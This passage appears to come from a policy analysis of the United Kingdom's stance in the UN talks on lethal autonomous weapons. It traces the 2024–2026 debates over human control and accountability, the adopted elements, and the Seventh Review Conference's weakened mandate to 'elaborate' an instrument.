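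The UK's preference was consistent with its view that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life, including when they set its limits. But in 2024 it had insisted on meaningful human control, and it now favoured a phrase that did not require control to be human. The delegate accepted that there was "further work to do" on how, and to what ends, states should exercise control.

### Risks and accountability

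The UK's 2024 submission does not mention bias, although the joint paper of 2022 covered automation bias. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a machine transcript from 2 September, Mexico argues that possible bias in algorithms requires testing weapons in conditions as unpredictable as real combat. The UK relied on more general safeguards: technical standards, rigorous field testing, training, and attention to any change in a system or its surroundings after the system enters service. These safeguards might expose a biased target-recognition system, but only if the testers look for bias.

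Another dispute concerned a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch complained in January 2026 that this requirement had disappeared from the text, but similar wording was back by the final session. In its 2024 submission, the UK said that personnel must understand how to use a system and what effect to expect. This standard covers predictability fairly well but does not cover traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards why a weapon struck what it did.

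The UK has consistently said that once a weapon is deployed, responsibility rests with trained operators and with commanders at every level. In 2024, it also addressed the concern that spreading human control over many stages would blur responsibility. It wrote that its approach "should not be read to mean that command accountability is being shifted" to developers, who must instead supply something that users can rely on. The UN left this sentence out of the shortened version of the UK's text that it printed.

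This does not fully deal with a weapon that behaves in a way neither its testers nor its commander foresaw. In den Bosch told Reuters that some states wanted new rules to bridge supposed gaps in accountability. The UK replied that a human remains "the accountable actor as a matter of law". That rules out blaming the machine, but it does not show that a court could find any particular person at fault.

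### The elements of September 2026

The group adopted its set of elements by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. In den Bosch summarised them at a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine transcript). In the order the UK had preferred, they contain a definition, an affirmation that humanitarian law applies, related prohibitions and regulations, and a requirement of control and human judgement. They also include measures to reduce risks and ensure accountability. They are not a treaty. The group recommended that the review conference endorse them and decide what should follow.

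The prohibitions ended up close to the British legal position. Those the European Union listed on 1 September as having its support all concerned weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, such as those that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The November 2024 draft had also included a separate ban on using weapons without appropriate human control and judgement, but this was later dropped. By January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, the text required such control but did not make clear that its absence warranted a prohibition.

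Delegations weakened other parts in the last week. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some states would not accept "shall" in it, because it sounded like treaty language, and in den Bosch thought "should" might water down existing obligations. Further cuts followed. In Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the organisation reported that the final text had lost its references to:

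- design and development;
- international law beyond humanitarian law;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", and Austria blamed "a few delegations" without naming them. Neither accused the UK. The transcripts partly support Human Rights Watch's claim, since the United States had argued against the broad reference to international law, as had Turkey.

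The UK had more reason than most states to object to the removal of design and development from the text, because both its account of human control and the 2023 draft articles gave those stages so much weight. On 3 September, before the final cuts, the British delegate called the revised draft "a clearer and more concise text", according to the United Nations machine transcript. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and regretted the deletions. The British delegate told the same meeting that the UK "warmly welcomes the adoption by consensus", and did not mention what had been cut.

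## Has the UK backed negotiations on a binding treaty?

The UK was not part of the main joint call for negotiations in 2025, and it has not asked for a negotiating mandate in its known statements in Geneva. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a mandate, but no report of the talks names the UK as having done so.

### From the 2021 conference to the 2023 mandate

In 2020 the UK described existing rules as "more than sufficient", so it had little reason to ask for negotiations on a binding treaty. This indicates its preference but doesn't establish that it used its veto. Shortly before the Sixth Review Conference met in December 2021, the United States rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. The conference compromised on a mandate to consider "possible measures", which suited the UK well enough, and the UK proposed a manual in 2022.

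In November 2023, the CCW's parties agreed the mandate that led to the rolling text. The mandate left the nature of the instrument open, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so governments could accept the mandate whether or not they wanted a treaty. The UK accepted it. It was the first three-year mandate for the group of governmental experts, as the Netherlands noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group was to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, but preferably finish by the end of 2025.

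Two weeks after that decision, the Lords committee that had taken evidence from Minor and Hinds published its report, *Proceed with Caution*. The committee thought the government had fallen short of its ambitions and urged it to lead by example in the international talks. It recognised that binding and non-binding outcomes both had advocates, and did not insist on a treaty because it cared more about reaching an effective instrument quickly. In its response of February 2024, the government maintained that humanitarian law already provided a sound framework and declined to adopt the operational definition of autonomous weapons that the committee wanted.

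### Votes and a statement in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, and they pass by majority vote, so no single government can block them. The UK voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, neither of which called for treaty negotiations. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second arranged informal consultations in New York in May 2025.

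At the New York consultations, the UK helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress" on these weapons. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* quotes the statement and argues that its real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject away from Geneva. The quoted words express a strong preference for Geneva, but the motive is the group's inference, and the UK had voted to hold the New York meeting.

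Later resolutions addressed a treaty more directly. The UK was not among the 21 sponsors listed on a draft that the United Nations published in October 2025. The draft asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements with future negotiations in view, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 156 states backed it. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". According to Løvold (2026), 163 countries voted for it on 29 October 2026 in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Nine abstained, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

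The UK therefore did not vote against negotiations in 2026, although its main co-sponsor in Geneva did. The totals do not show whether the UK voted in favour or abstained. A vote in favour would not have committed it to a treaty, because the resolution used the phrase "an instrument".

### The call of September 2025

On 5 September 2025, Brazil told the expert group that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that the states it spoke for were ready to begin them within the CCW. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) names 39 parties to the convention and three observer states, but not the UK.

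Sixteen of the UK's NATO allies joined the statement, including France and Germany. So did six of the seven European states behind the 2022 two-tier paper; the seventh, the Netherlands, was chairing the group. None of the 11 sponsors of the draft articles joined. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement on behalf of 44 states, and again no sponsor of the draft articles had joined.

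Moyes, writing for Article 36 a week after the September session, complained that the UK kept calling the CCW its preferred forum but would not agree to negotiate there. He called joining a statement in favour of such negotiations "a very low level of ask". His criticism was fair, since the statement proposed negotiating "an instrument" in the CCW, and the UK could have signed it without giving up its view that existing law was sufficient.

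However, there was a reasonable case for waiting, since Brazil's group itself described the text as a work in progress and the mandate had another year to run. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, the United Kingdom (2025) said the mandate set a definite goal and allowed "good time" to reach it. It wanted the rolling text to be the basis for "further discussions and deliberations", and did not mention negotiations.

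The UK also regretted that the meeting had dealt only with administrative and procedural matters. According to Reaching Critical Will, it lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Such a limited meeting supports the UK's claim that it wanted the forum to do more, and also shows how little the forum could do.

The case for waiting weakened in September 2026, when the group adopted its elements by consensus. By then, Automated Decision Research had counted more than 70 states that supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

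### The Seventh Review Conference

At the preparatory meeting that September, the British delegate looked forward to "a new mandate that builds on the results" of the expert group. The delegate said the mandate should command broad support, preserve the consensus and allow meaningful progress within the CCW, according to the United Nations machine transcript. The delegate did not say whether it should be a mandate to negotiate.

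Other delegations were more direct. Austria said another deliberative mandate would not solve anything and asked for negotiations on a protocol. Switzerland opposed simply renewing the existing mandate. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, whatever its wording, and suggested expert subgroups. France said the new mandate could be a negotiating one but offered to work on any version that could win consensus. The UK could have taken France's position without endangering the consensus it wanted to preserve.

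Two formal proposals followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, circulated a draft mandate for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol due by the end of that period. Between the two proposals, on 22 October, Ireland led another joint call on autonomous weapons. The Guardian reported on 6 November that the UK had not backed that call.

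The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. Russia wanted to confine observers, above all the European Union, to a slot at the end of the day, and it blocked the agenda on the first morning. The UK had opposed this restriction the week before. It said that moving observers to the end "implies that they have nothing to add" (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

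Once the talks got going, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that advocates for international law, so its judgements are those of a treaty supporter. It describes the text weakening in stages:

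- **Thursday evening:** delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. Some wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon:** a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing humanitarian law, with further rules "where appropriate".
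- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** after several concessions by the treaty's supporters, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3:30:** "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Elaborating a text can involve much the same work as negotiating one, and diplomats have used both words for drafting treaties. The loss of the word "protocol", which had already disappeared before Russia's last objection, mattered more because it left undecided whether the result will be law. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the deal as two years to suggest regulations that could be legally binding or optional. The parties would have to agree again to turn the instrument into a protocol, and any of them could refuse.

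It is unclear whether the UK supported Schialer's draft, and no British statement for or against it is known. Schialer's consultations with delegations and the drafting on the last Friday were both private. Løvold does not name the states in the majority that backed a protocol by 2028, so the UK may have been among them.

Two accounts of the failure focus on other states and do not mention the UK. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Løvold writes that the final objection to the word "negotiate" came from Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If Russia's instructions were as reported, a British endorsement alone would not have secured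 a mandate. It would have made the UK's position clear, and the United States would have had one fewer ally whose silence it could read as agreement.

### Why the UK prefers Geneva

Ministers have defended the Geneva process more often than they have said whether they support a treaty. In September 2024, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned the UN General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules". The following month, a member of Parliament asked whether ministers supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Article 36, a defence minister replied by citing the expert group's mandate and said that the UK was "working constructively and proactively" to fulfil it. This reply leaves unclear whether the UK supports a treaty.

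In an answer on 13 November 2025, Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, called the CCW "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and said its conclusions would therefore have "the most meaningful impact". He added that the UK wanted to encourage agreement on "appropriate norms and standards".

The argument from consensus is a serious reason to negotiate in the CCW, but it doesn't justify avoiding negotiations. A treaty that Russia, China and the United States all accepted would cover far more of the world's advanced weapons than one they ignored. Even South Africa, which wanted a clear negotiating mandate, warned the preparatory meeting against moving the talks elsewhere and dividing states further. The 2025 joint statement, the proposal by the seven states and Schialer's draft all kept the talks in the CCW.

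In its November 2025 paper, the UK called the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture" and promised to keep encouraging states to join them. Governments negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, without the largest military powers. The UK evidently thinks a treaty can be worth having without those powers.

The same paper contains better evidence for the UK's side. According to the paper, the CCW's protocol on landmines had become more relevant over the past year because states leaving the mine ban would soon be bound by that protocol alone. A weaker rule that more governments accept can remain in force when a stronger one loses members. The UK could fairly argue that a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would provide a similar minimum, but states would first have to negotiate one.

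States could also start negotiations without consensus if the review conference could not agree on a mandate, an option that Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to and Panama raised at the preparatory meeting. Under Article 8 of the convention, a conference on a proposed protocol must follow if a majority of the parties (currently 65 states) agree. However, the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore make opponents choose between attending a negotiation and staying away, but could not easily force a result on them.

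Expertise is the other advantage Doughty claimed for the CCW. The British delegate made a similar point in September 2026, asking that any future process draw on legal, military and technical knowledge. Nobody proposed doing without such expertise, and the seven states wanted an expert group to conduct the negotiations. Some technical questions remain open. France listed legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and the practical side of testing and accountability. The United States agreed that the group needed more time on modifications. Negotiators with technical advisers could settle these questions, and a deadline might help them.

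The UK's support for elements that do not prejudge the instrument's nature implies a further reason, that states should agree on an instrument's content before its legal form. This has some appeal, since a government can hardly judge a treaty before knowing what it will require. SIPRI (2025) found that states' positions are more nuanced than they appear in the talks, where the choice can falsely seem to be only whether to negotiate a binding instrument. Postponing the question of form let opponents and supporters of a treaty work on the same text.

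But the two questions are harder to separate than this suggests. The September 2026 dispute over "shall" and "should", for example, was partly about whether the text would become law. Taking substance first also implies an eventual decision on form. The group had agreed on substance by then, though only in a reduced version, and Switzerland called negotiations "the logical next step". The UK asked for a mandate that built on the results, but did not say what further agreement on substance it was waiting for.

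The UK's remaining argument, and its oldest, is that existing law is sufficient and new obligations are therefore unnecessary. Russia told the preparatory meeting much the same. But Friday's "framework protocol" would mostly have specified how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and strengthened its implementation, as the UK had recommended since 2022. The UK could object that a treaty fixes its wording for decades, or that governments might take a rule's absence from the text as permission. Both are real risks in codifying any law, but they concern how to write a protocol, and the UK could have raised them in a negotiation.
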